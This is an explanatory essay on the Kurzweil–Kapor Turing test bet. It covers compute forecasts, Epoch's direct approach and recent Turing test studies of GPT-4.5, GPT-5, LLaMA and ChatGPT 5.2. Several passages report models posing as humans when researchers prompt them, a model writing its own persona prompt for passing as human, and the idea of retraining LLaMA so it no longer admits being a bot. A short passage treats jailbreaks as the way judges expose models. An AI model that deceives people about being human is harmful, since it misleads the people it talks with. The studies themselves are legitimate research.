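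They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that running today's software faster would not be enough and that better software required "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition." They said a "complexity brake" slows progress toward that understanding. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces their explanation that scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system more deeply. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Each discovery therefore makes the remaining task look larger, and steady exponential progress becomes unlikely.

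AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into three possible sources of the software. Engineers could understand the brain, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that:

- understanding would come too slowly, because major findings such as the brain's ability to reorganize itself arrive at irregular intervals
- duplication would also require understanding, since a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, in the analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, is not enough to simulate its flight
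- AI built from scratch was too brittle, and in an example that Fookeer, in *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?*, repeats, medical programs full of facts about the body couldn't infer that a tightrope walker has good balance.

Allen and Greaves also objected that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that such trends can stop holding. Kurzweil replied within days. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) collects extracts in which he compares technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he argued, individual research projects are unpredictable, while price-performance follows a smooth curve.

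The analogy works reasonably well for the price of computing, to which thousands of separate projects contribute. It is weaker for understanding the brain, where one missing idea can hold up everyone. Kurzweil also had no curve that tracked this understanding. AI Impacts found the same gap in the opposing argument by Allen and Greaves, who described progress as slow but didn't measure it, so readers could not tell whether it was too slow for a particular date.

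Kurzweil disputed the claim that every neural circuit is different. He argued that the genome's tens of millions of bytes of instructions could not produce hundreds of trillions of bytes of unique design, so most of the brain had to be repetition. He estimated that the cortex had about a billion pattern recognizers, though his book a year later put the number at 300 million. He added that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding it. He expected researchers to learn how the parts worked and use that knowledge to guide AI.

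### What text turned out to contain

Developers of language models took the third of AI Impacts' routes, building from scratch. A model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. It processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A training program then adjusts the weights so that the model would give the token that came next a slightly higher probability. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of text, then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies.

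Engineers built language models without brain scans or a theory of cognition, so the first stage of Kurzweil's plan, brain scanning, proved unnecessary for fluent conversation. That stage made his schedule depend on neuroscience, and Allen and Greaves may well have been right about the pace of that field. But they were wrong to assume that software had to wait for the science. An ordinary chatbot can now explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance.

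Kurzweil had allowed for this outcome. The notes of his 2006 lecture list both AI research and brain science as sources of the methods he expected to need. In a letter to *Commentary* magazine, he described translation programs that a group at Google had made by having self-organizing software compare English and Arabic texts, though nobody in the group spoke Arabic. This example is closer to how language models developed than anything in his plan to reverse-engineer the brain, and his preference for pattern recognition over rules has held up well.

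Kurzweil was largely right to assume that a machine could get its education by reading, but he underestimated how much of its ability would come from reading. In his plan, the machine already had a brain-like design before it started reading. A language model has a simple, repetitive design and gets nearly everything else from text. Chinchilla, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 billion bytes, about 6,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain's design. This fits the distinction he drew in 2011 between a small inborn design and the much larger amount that a brain or an AI learns.

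This training is very inefficient by human standards. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which would take a person about 24,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Training on text alone doesn't produce a good conversationalist, so developers add the training on conversations and ratings. That later stage resembles the learning from people that Kurzweil proposed in his reply to Kapor, although it doesn't require a body.

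Kapor was right that people cannot state most of what they know, but he wrongly concluded that books would lack this knowledge. English speakers say "a big red ball," not "a red big ball," though few could explain why. A model can learn the rule without seeing it stated, because millions of sentences follow it. Descriptions of spilled coffee, sore feet and awkward dinners likewise contain a lot of information about physical and emotional life that their writers never meant to teach.

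Text surely doesn't capture some tacit knowledge, such as the feel of balancing a bicycle. But a judge can't ask a candidate to ride one, so the machine only has to talk about cycling as a cyclist would, and cyclists have written a lot about it. Language models have already passed for people in short text conversations, which is hard to reconcile with Kapor's view that bodies and feelings are indispensable. His argument could still hold for the bet's two-hour interviews, where a determined judge has time to ask about experiences that nobody writes about.

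### The computing that training takes

Comparing a computer's speed with a brain's accounts only for the computing needed to run a finished program. Kurzweil's projection left out the much larger amount of computing needed to train a language model.

Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so Chinchilla needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types, it needs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second, about one-seventieth of the 10^14 that Kurzweil now prefers as an estimate for the brain.

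Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text:

6 × (7 × 10^10 weights) × (1.4 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper from Epoch AI, puts the largest training run up to early 2023 at about 10^25 operations. With the same amount of computing, the finished model could talk at ten tokens a second for about 13,000 years. Companies have trained larger models since.

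A machine that performs 10^14 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to do 10^25 of them, and one that performs 10^16 would take 32 years. The $1,000 computer that Kurzweil projected for around 2023 would therefore have been fast enough to run such a model but far too slow to train it. A human brain would also perform roughly 10^25 operations while growing up, if his older estimate of 10^16 per second were right. If the brain performs 10^14 per second, the training run used about a hundred times as many operations as a brain does while growing up.

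Training costs correspondingly more. The chip price behind the $51 estimate for one trial of the bet is 86 cents per hour for each H100. At peak speed, one of these chips would take 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, which would cost $2.4 million. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40% of it the chips alone would cost $6 million. A large company can easily afford this and can then make as many copies of the model as it likes.

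### Forecasting from prediction error

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a method called the direct approach, which forecasts human-level performance from a model's prediction error. They use the error to calculate how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The method doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

The error, or loss, measures how surprising the model finds each actual next token, on average. It falls in a regular way as models grow and read more. DeepMind's researchers fitted this formula in the work that produced Chinchilla:

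L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. E is the error that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The rest of the error, δ = L − E, comes from the model's imperfections.

In information theory, δ has a second meaning. It is the average amount of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that each token gives an ideal judge for deciding between a human source and the model. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops on reaching a confidence of γ. The expected number of tokens is then about

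K = s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) ÷ δ

The factor s, called the "slowdown," accounts for human judges missing much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. For an ideal judge, s = 1.

For example, if δ = 0.1 and a judge wants to be 90% sure, the middle terms give 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. An ideal judge would need 1.76 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 18 tokens, about a sentence. A judge 50 times slower would need about 880, or a page and a half. Halving δ doubles both numbers.

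Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the idea with chess. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would almost always finish a game undetected, since few games last that long. It would then presumably play about as well as a grandmaster.

The computing needed for training rises steeply with the length of the passage. With DeepMind's constants, making the judge read ten times as much text takes about three million times as much computing.

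The same formula can give a rough estimate for the bet. A candidate who spends half of a two-hour interview typing at 40 words a minute would produce 2,400 words, or about 3,200 tokens. The next table shows how much training compute a model would need to keep an average judge below 90% certainty over that many tokens.

| Judge's slowdown | Training operations needed | Compared with the largest run up to early 2023 |
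|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 billion times as much |
| 50 | 8 × 10^29 | 80,000 times as much |
| 250 | 2 × 10^25 | Twice as much |

The answer depends heavily on the judge. Epoch's team guessed that the slowdown is probably between about 10 and 290, a range that covers the whole table. The length of the interview matters nearly as much. By the same calculation, a model trained with as much computing as Chinchilla would go undetected for about fourteen minutes against a judge with a slowdown of 50, longer than the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

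These figures are upper limits on the computing required because they are based on copying human text. As Barnett stresses in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a machine can be good at a task without imitating people. The Turing test does require imitation, but the figures are probably still too high for it. The machine has to play only one believable person, not reproduce the statistics of everything people write. Training on conversations can also improve an impersonation in ways the formula leaves out.

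Epoch AI used the method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. With its default settings, the 2023 model gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* warns that these results illustrate what trends imply, not its authors' full opinion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model gave a 53% chance by 2070 when it used settings from a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters' own estimate was 3.75%, so they evidently didn't believe the model's result.

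The method also rests on several assumptions about language and judges. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the method elegant but noted that its error formula has many adjustable constants. The estimate of E is a particular concern because, as a commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected, E is only the limit for one type of model and one set of data, and may not equal the true unpredictability of human writing. If E is higher than that, some detectable difference would remain however large the model became.

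δ is also limited because, strictly, it measures only how fast a judge gathers evidence while reading a human's text. The rate for the model's text can be different, and it can't be determined from the prediction error.

Sempere also objected to the slowdown factor because judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it, and because real people sometimes mistake a sign of a machine for a sign of a human. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the factor by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its source. Researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with an ideal judge's.

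For the bet, rare but obvious mistakes matter more. The formula assumes that confidence rises gradually and stops close to the chosen level. Sempere points out that a model's output might be perfect except for an occasional giveaway, like the malformed hands in early AI-generated pictures. One such mistake in two hours could take a judge from uncertain to sure. The calculation also assumes that successive tokens add evidence at a steady average rate, which fits badly with a life story that proves inconsistent only when the judge returns to something from the first ten minutes.

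The judge in the formula also only reads the text and asks no questions. In a Turing test, the judge can steer the conversation toward whatever the machine does worst and so collect far more evidence from each reply. The computing needed to pass under good questioning could therefore be much greater than the estimates in the table.

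## Turing tests of language models and the distance to the bet's test

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, persuaded about a third of its judges in 2014 that it was human. When Kurzweil talked to the chatbot himself, it repeated itself and lost track of the conversation, and he did not use the result to claim the bet fifteen years early. The persona also made the test easier. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the judges may have tolerated more from a young boy than from an adult.

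Since then, language models have beaten people in three-party tests, which Goostman never did. But these tests involved much less questioning than the bet's two-hour interviews, and most of the judges had no special knowledge of AI. How close the models are to passing the bet's test depends on how much the results would change with longer interviews and better judges.

### Five-minute tests

Some researchers used an easier form of the test, in which the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. About 1.5 million people played a two-minute online version called *Human or Not?*. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players talking to a language model recognized it 60% of the time. In this form, though, the judge has no real person to compare the machine with.

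Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party form. They released their results in 2025 and published them in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Their 284 participants, who were undergraduates and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen and had five minutes to question both. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives these win rates:

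| Machine | Persona prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

OpenAI made GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta made LLaMA. ELIZA is a 1960s program that picks out keywords and fits them into stock replies. The persona prompt instructed the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

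With the prompt, GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the judges than the humans did. One Manifold trader who had played the game online pointed out that a judge can be right half the time by guessing. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 were right only 27% of the time, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how people write. Bergen argues that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

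Most judges made small talk or asked about daily life, opinions and feelings. Jones and Bergen found that judges were right most often when they said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, identifying GPT-4.5 in 31% of games when it was given a persona, compared with 24%. This may be because they could ask about the campus they shared with the human they were comparing it with.

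Nearly a quarter of the judges who talked with ELIZA, a sixty-year-old keyword program, picked it as the human over a real person, which shows how little some judges learned in five minutes. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, perhaps because some judges were looking for the polished style of a modern chatbot and became less suspicious when they didn't find it.

Temtsin and colleagues object to the personas. In an earlier two-party test, the San Diego researchers had told GPT-4 to be "young and kind of sassy", poorly informed and bad at math, an instruction that resembles the trick behind Eugene Goostman. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of intelligence, but it matters less for the bet, whose rules also let the computer invent a character. A developer who wanted to win would choose one that suited the machine.

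Two other studies from 2026 found that people confuse models with humans. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats and asked everyone to identify the humans, and the participants sometimes chose models. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests from 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, on tasks that included conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colors.

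### Fifteen-minute tests

Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a fixed length of fifteen minutes. 205 people recruited online played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. With both models given a persona prompt, judges were right in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMA, so the models' win rates were 59% and 56%.

Temtsin and colleagues note that these results are closer to 50% than GPT-4.5's 73%, and ask whether even longer games would change the outcome. But the 73% and 59% figures come from different models. LLaMA played with a persona at both lengths and won 56% of its games each time, so tripling the time made no visible difference to its win rate.

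A small decline could still have gone unnoticed. Even if all 396 games had involved either GPT-5 or LLaMA, the margin of error for each model would have been about seven percentage points, and fewer than 396 did. The conversations were also much shorter than the bet's interviews. A judge who divides fifteen minutes equally between two conversations spends seven and a half minutes on each, one-sixteenth the length of an interview in the bet.

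### The test GPT-4-Turbo failed

The clearest defeat for a language model came at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-party games with no time limit. Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of them, giving it a win rate of 3%.

The team tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. The judge and the human foil sat in separate rooms, and each person took part in only one game. The judge used a separate laptop for each conversation and practiced beforehand with a dummy chatbot. Because Turing said the judge should not be an expert on machines, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

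They also ran Turing's original man–woman game 37 times to find out what the pass mark would be. Judges identified the players correctly in 16 games, so the men won 57% of the time. Copeland reads Turing's criterion as requiring a machine to do at least as well. The sample is too small to distinguish 57% from 50%, but GPT-4-Turbo would fail either way, since it fell far short of even the 30% in Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5's 73% in San Diego would have met all of these marks, while LLaMA's 56% would have narrowly missed the men's score.

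Temtsin and colleagues think short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but their own data give this explanation little support. Their games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the man–woman games about 24. Game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and the judges were right in all four games that ended within five minutes.

The model and its prompt probably explain more. GPT-4-Turbo came out in 2023, more than a year before GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to pose as a student at the university, but also to use formal language while making frequent grammatical errors, keep to two sentences and seldom ask questions. Few students chat like this. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by producing text. Unless the researchers' software added a delay, the speed of the replies could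 have given it away.

The setting seems to have mattered too. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 21% of its games in San Diego. A machine with that win rate would have about a 0.2% chance of winning at most one of 37 games, so bad luck probably doesn't explain GPT-4-Turbo's score. The judges in New Zealand could take as long as they wanted, had practiced, and were from the same university as the foil. Any of these could have made them harder to fool than someone playing a series of timed games online.

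In another small test with a similar outcome, Temtsin and colleagues found that judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. They believe the result may apply to other language models because progress has become incremental. The San Diego results make that doubtful. Repeating their procedure with a newer model and a better prompt would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

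### A longer test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to fail a Turing test in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games with people recruited through Tampere University. 17 judges gave the right final verdict, 16 gave the wrong one and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

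Each participant played two games at once, as the judge in one and the human foil in the other. The judge typed a question, saw the person's answer and the model's answer together, and guessed which was human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Because the answers appeared together, the judge could not use the speed of a reply as a clue. The software also prompted the model to match the length of the person's answer.

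ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the experiment that the participants had received and asked for instructions that would let a language model pass as human. Bergen had thought, based on the San Diego results, that models could appear human but were less able to work out what appearing human required. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out well enough for this test.

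The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions and nobody asked more than thirteen. The judges presumably spent much of the time answering another judge and waiting for replies. A judge in the bet could ask far more questions in two hours.

The sample was also small. Segersven and Henttonen counted the test as passed if the judges did not do significantly better than chance. Of the 33 judges who reached a definite verdict, 52% were right, but the margin of error runs from about 35% to 67%, so Finnish judges could still be able to identify the model two times in three.

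The judges explained their guesses after every question. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these 178 explanations by the kind of clue the judge had used and gave each kind a score between −1 (always wrong) and 1 (always right), with 0 for chance.

| What the judge relied on | Share of guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
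| Known abilities and limits of language models | 13% | 0.29 |
| Evidence of a body and physical surroundings | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did much worse than chance, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person and the model wrote it readily. One judge gave a missing comma and a slang word as reasons for a guess. Judges who used what they knew about language models scored best, which is consistent with the success of jailbreaks in San Diego. However, there were only 24 such guesses in Finland, so their high score could be due to chance.

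### Whether better judges would catch the machines

Special knowledge of a subject can help a judge. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This supports Kapor's argument about bodily experience, at least when the judge has had the experience being discussed. The Finnish judges, who had no such specialty, did no better when they looked for signs of a body.

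The models' text contains clues that most people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had computer programs judge 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego test and decide which conversation in each pair was with a human rather than a model. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right 78% of the time. The original interrogators were right 55% of the time.

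The persona prompts fooled both Claude and the human judges. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against models without a persona to 59% against models with one, and the human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the choice of words, did about equally well with and without personas. The bet's rules forbid judges to use such software, but its success means that the models' writing still differed from human writing in ways a skilled judge could look for.

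Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied the clues that distinguish a model's writing from a person's. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple statistical program that measured features such as length, punctuation and typing errors distinguished people's answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's 93%. GPT-5 used denser punctuation, repeated itself more and made fewer typing errors.

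People found GPT-5 much harder to detect than GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a sensitivity score on which zero is no better than guessing. The score fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5 when people had to pick the human answer, and from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to pick the AI's.

Frequent use of chatbots is probably not enough to make someone a good judge. Among the people judging GPT-5's answers, frequent users did better at picking the AI's answer but not at picking the human one. In the San Diego test, according to Hager and colleagues, neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models made a consistent difference. A judge who studied the signs of AI in advance might do considerably better, and the bet's committee is free to choose such a judge.

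It is less clear how much a longer conversation would help judges. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and the judges' accuracy, which stayed near chance at most lengths. But all the conversations came from five-minute games, so they provide no evidence about what a judge would notice after an hour.

### How the tests compare with the bet

| Test | Time | Judges | Human foils per judge | Condition for passing | Result |
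|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | Two hours per candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three | Two "human" verdicts, and a median rank that matches or beats two foils | Not yet held |
| San Diego, main test | Five minutes for both conversations | Students and online participants | One | Win rate of at least 50% | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMA 56% |
| San Diego, repeat | Fifteen minutes for both conversations | Online participants | One | Win rate of at least 50% | GPT-5 59%, LLaMA 56% |
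| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, 14 minutes on average | University members without AI expertise | One | Win rate at least equal to the men's in the man–woman game | GPT-4-Turbo 3%, men 57% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers who were also foils | One | Final verdicts not significantly better than chance | 17 of 36 verdicts correct |

The scoring rules of the bet would not be much of an obstacle to a model that kept up the best of these results. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that it beat a single foil with odds of 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1. Suppose that the same odds held against each of three foils. The chance that a judge would rank the computer as the most human of the four is then

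2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 47%

The same reasoning gives it a 30% chance of second place, 16% of third and 6% of last. The next table shows the chance of passing a trial based on three judges' rankings, assuming that the judges decide independently and that each calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

| Win rate against one foil | Where a model achieved it | Passes one trial of the bet | Passes at least two of three |
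|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | GPT-4.5, five minutes | 90% | 97% |
| 59% | GPT-5, fifteen minutes | 71% | 80% |
| 56% | LLaMA, five and fifteen minutes | 66% | 73% |
| 36% | GPT-4.5 without a persona, five minutes | 33% | 26% |
| 3% | GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

GPT-4.5 would very probably have won the bet for Kurzweil if it had been as convincing for two hours as it was for five minutes. No one knows whether any model can do that, because none of these experiments came close to two hours of continuous questioning by one judge.

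### What could expose a model in two hours

A language model can answer questions on more subjects than any person, and a judge can check for this by moving from Roman law to plumbing to organic chemistry. Telling the model to play someone ignorant works in a short chat, but real ignorance has a pattern. A nurse who remembers no chemistry from school will still know a good deal about drugs, and someone with no interest in football may know about the local team because a brother follows it. The model's answers have to fit a believable pattern even on subjects its prompt never mentioned. If it answers almost every question with "I don't know", it may look evasive beside three human foils who answer freely.

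An invented life story carries a similar risk, and Kurzweil expected it to be one of the machine's main difficulties. If each side types steadily for half of a two-hour interview, the conversation comes to about 5,000 words, which a current model can process again before every reply, so forgetting is no longer the biggest danger. Contradictions are more likely to come from details that the model makes up only when the judge asks for them. For example, it might write that it moved to Leeds at nine, and an hour later describe a teacher there who taught it to read, though most children learn to read before that age.

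A developer could reduce this risk by writing a detailed biography in advance or by borrowing a real one. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two participants and decided which was the real researcher. In 7 of 10 games, they chose the system over a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and in 13 of 20, they chose the researcher over the system. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The rules discouraged questions about shared memories, which would have been the hardest for the system. The judges in the bet won't be able to ask such questions, because they won't know the person the computer claims to be.

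Jailbreaks may be a more serious threat, because a single success can expose the model. Suppose a judge makes 50 attempts during an interview and the model resists each with 99% probability. At least one attempt will succeed in about 40% of interviews. The computer could still pass if one judge caught it, but it would fail if two did, which at this rate would happen in about a third of trials. Short tests can easily miss a weakness that rare.

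Manifold traders raised training towards honesty as an obstacle, and it does rule out some systems. Temtsin and colleagues asked several chatbots whether they were bots and rejected any that admitted it. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all posed as people when researchers told them to. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, and he thought they seemed very good at it. Anyone can also retrain a model such as LLaMA, whose weights are free to download, so that it no longer admits to being a bot, so overcoming the obstacle depends mainly on whether someone wants to.

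### The odds

Forecasters on different sites gave the bet quite different odds in 2025. In October, 525 people answering Barnett's question on Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030 at 85%. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the chance that Kurzweil would win was 60% in July. In November, the chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test by the end of 2029 was 52% in another Manifold market, according to the site's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves* showed that market at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders.

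Differences in wording explain little of this gap, because the Metaculus question and the second Manifold market both ask whether an AI will pass the bet's test before 2030. Comments by Manifold traders suggest that practical problems influenced them, including the lack of any scheduled test and the training of commercial models to be honest. Prices in Manifold's larger markets may also be slow to correct. In June 2026, a trader who believed the true chance was 85% could expect to gain 57% by buying at 54%. But the play money would have been tied up for three and a half years, making the expected return about 14% a year, and the trader could perhaps have done better elsewhere.

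Forecasters also had to guess how demanding the committee would be. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test judged by experts was 10 May 2029. This implies a chance of only a little over 50% by the end of that year, close to Manifold's odds on the bet. If the 175 people who answered that Metaculus question thought like the 525 who answered the site's question on the bet, they must have expected the bet's judges to be easier to fool, or Kapor to concede.

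In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027. That system must meet four conditions, one of which is passing a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. Forecasters who expect a system to meet all four conditions by late 2027 must also expect a machine to pass this Turing test by then, but this test is much easier than the bet's.

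The 85% on Metaculus looks high for the bet itself. If the committee held one session and required two successful trials out of three, a computer exactly as convincing as real people would pass 59% of the time. To have an 85% chance, by the calculation behind the last table, it would need a win rate of about 62% against a single foil over two hours. GPT-5's win rate was 59% over fifteen minutes. Extra sessions or a concession by Kapor would improve Kurzweil's chances, while the possibility that nobody organizes a test would reduce them.

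## How the futurists' other dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil has made hundreds of other dated predictions, and many of the dates have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86% of the predictions for 2009 came true or nearly did. Two groups of volunteers who scored the 2009 chapter put the figure at 42% and 30%, and a third group put it at 24% for the 2019 chapter.

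Moravec's record is easier to follow, because he kept revising one forecast and explained why each time.

### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions in the 2009 chapter and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
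| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86% combines the first two rows. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He thought this was fair because the book made its predictions by decade rather than by year. But the chapter's first section, on computers, begins "It is now 2009", which most readers would take as a date.

One of Kurzweil's disputed predictions was that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate at the time of the brain's speed. In late 2010 the fastest machine, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start up a machine in 2012 that would reach it. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it a few years off. Both were describing the same shortfall, since an eightfold gap takes three years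 to close if speeds double every year.

Kurzweil extended this reasoning to the Turing test. In a film he was about to release, an AI named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but argued that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", since Kapor was implying that a pass would take centuries if it happened at all. This is a reasonable way to compare two views of the future but a poor way to score a forecast, because Kapor's prediction gives only one year, 2029, and a date is much easier to meet if it can slip by four years without counting as wrong.

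Kurzweil had also scored the chapter before. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critique by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", which together make 94%. The text of the chapter was the same both times, so the number of predictions depends on how the scorer divides it.

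### The volunteers' scores

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted an assessment by people other than Kurzweil. He first rated ten randomly chosen 2009 predictions himself. He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last. He then split the whole chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit.

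Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Armstrong's instructions, which he published in *Assessing Kurzweil* in January 2013, included these rules:

- Judge whether the statement was true in the United States by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two years' grace.
- Count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.
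- Decide what words such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and don't give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.
- Judge each statement separately, even if the one before it was false.
- Don't mark a statement down for being trivial.

The nine volunteers made 531 ratings. One rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the total, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference to the result. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated 171 statements and gave second opinions on 33. Its members could choose which statements to rate, and their instructions left out the rule about judging each one separately. That omission may have lowered the scores they gave, if they marked true statements as false because a nearby one was false.

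In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements from the 2019 chapter, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports that he asked them to rely on intuition when the wording was ambiguous and to ignore any changes the COVID-19 pandemic had caused.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
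|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Not comparable |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

About half of all the ratings for 2019 were an outright "false". A lower score is unsurprising, because twenty-year predictions are harder than ten-year ones. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the second assessment had no grace period.

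The 2020 volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. Armstrong measured this with each statement's standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the statement's average rating. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the volunteers answered "true" and half "false". The standard deviations averaged 0.97, or about one step on the scale. The volunteers all agreed on only five statements, which they rated false. The most divisive statement, at 1.7, was that computing would be so widespread that a student's lack of a computer would rarely matter.

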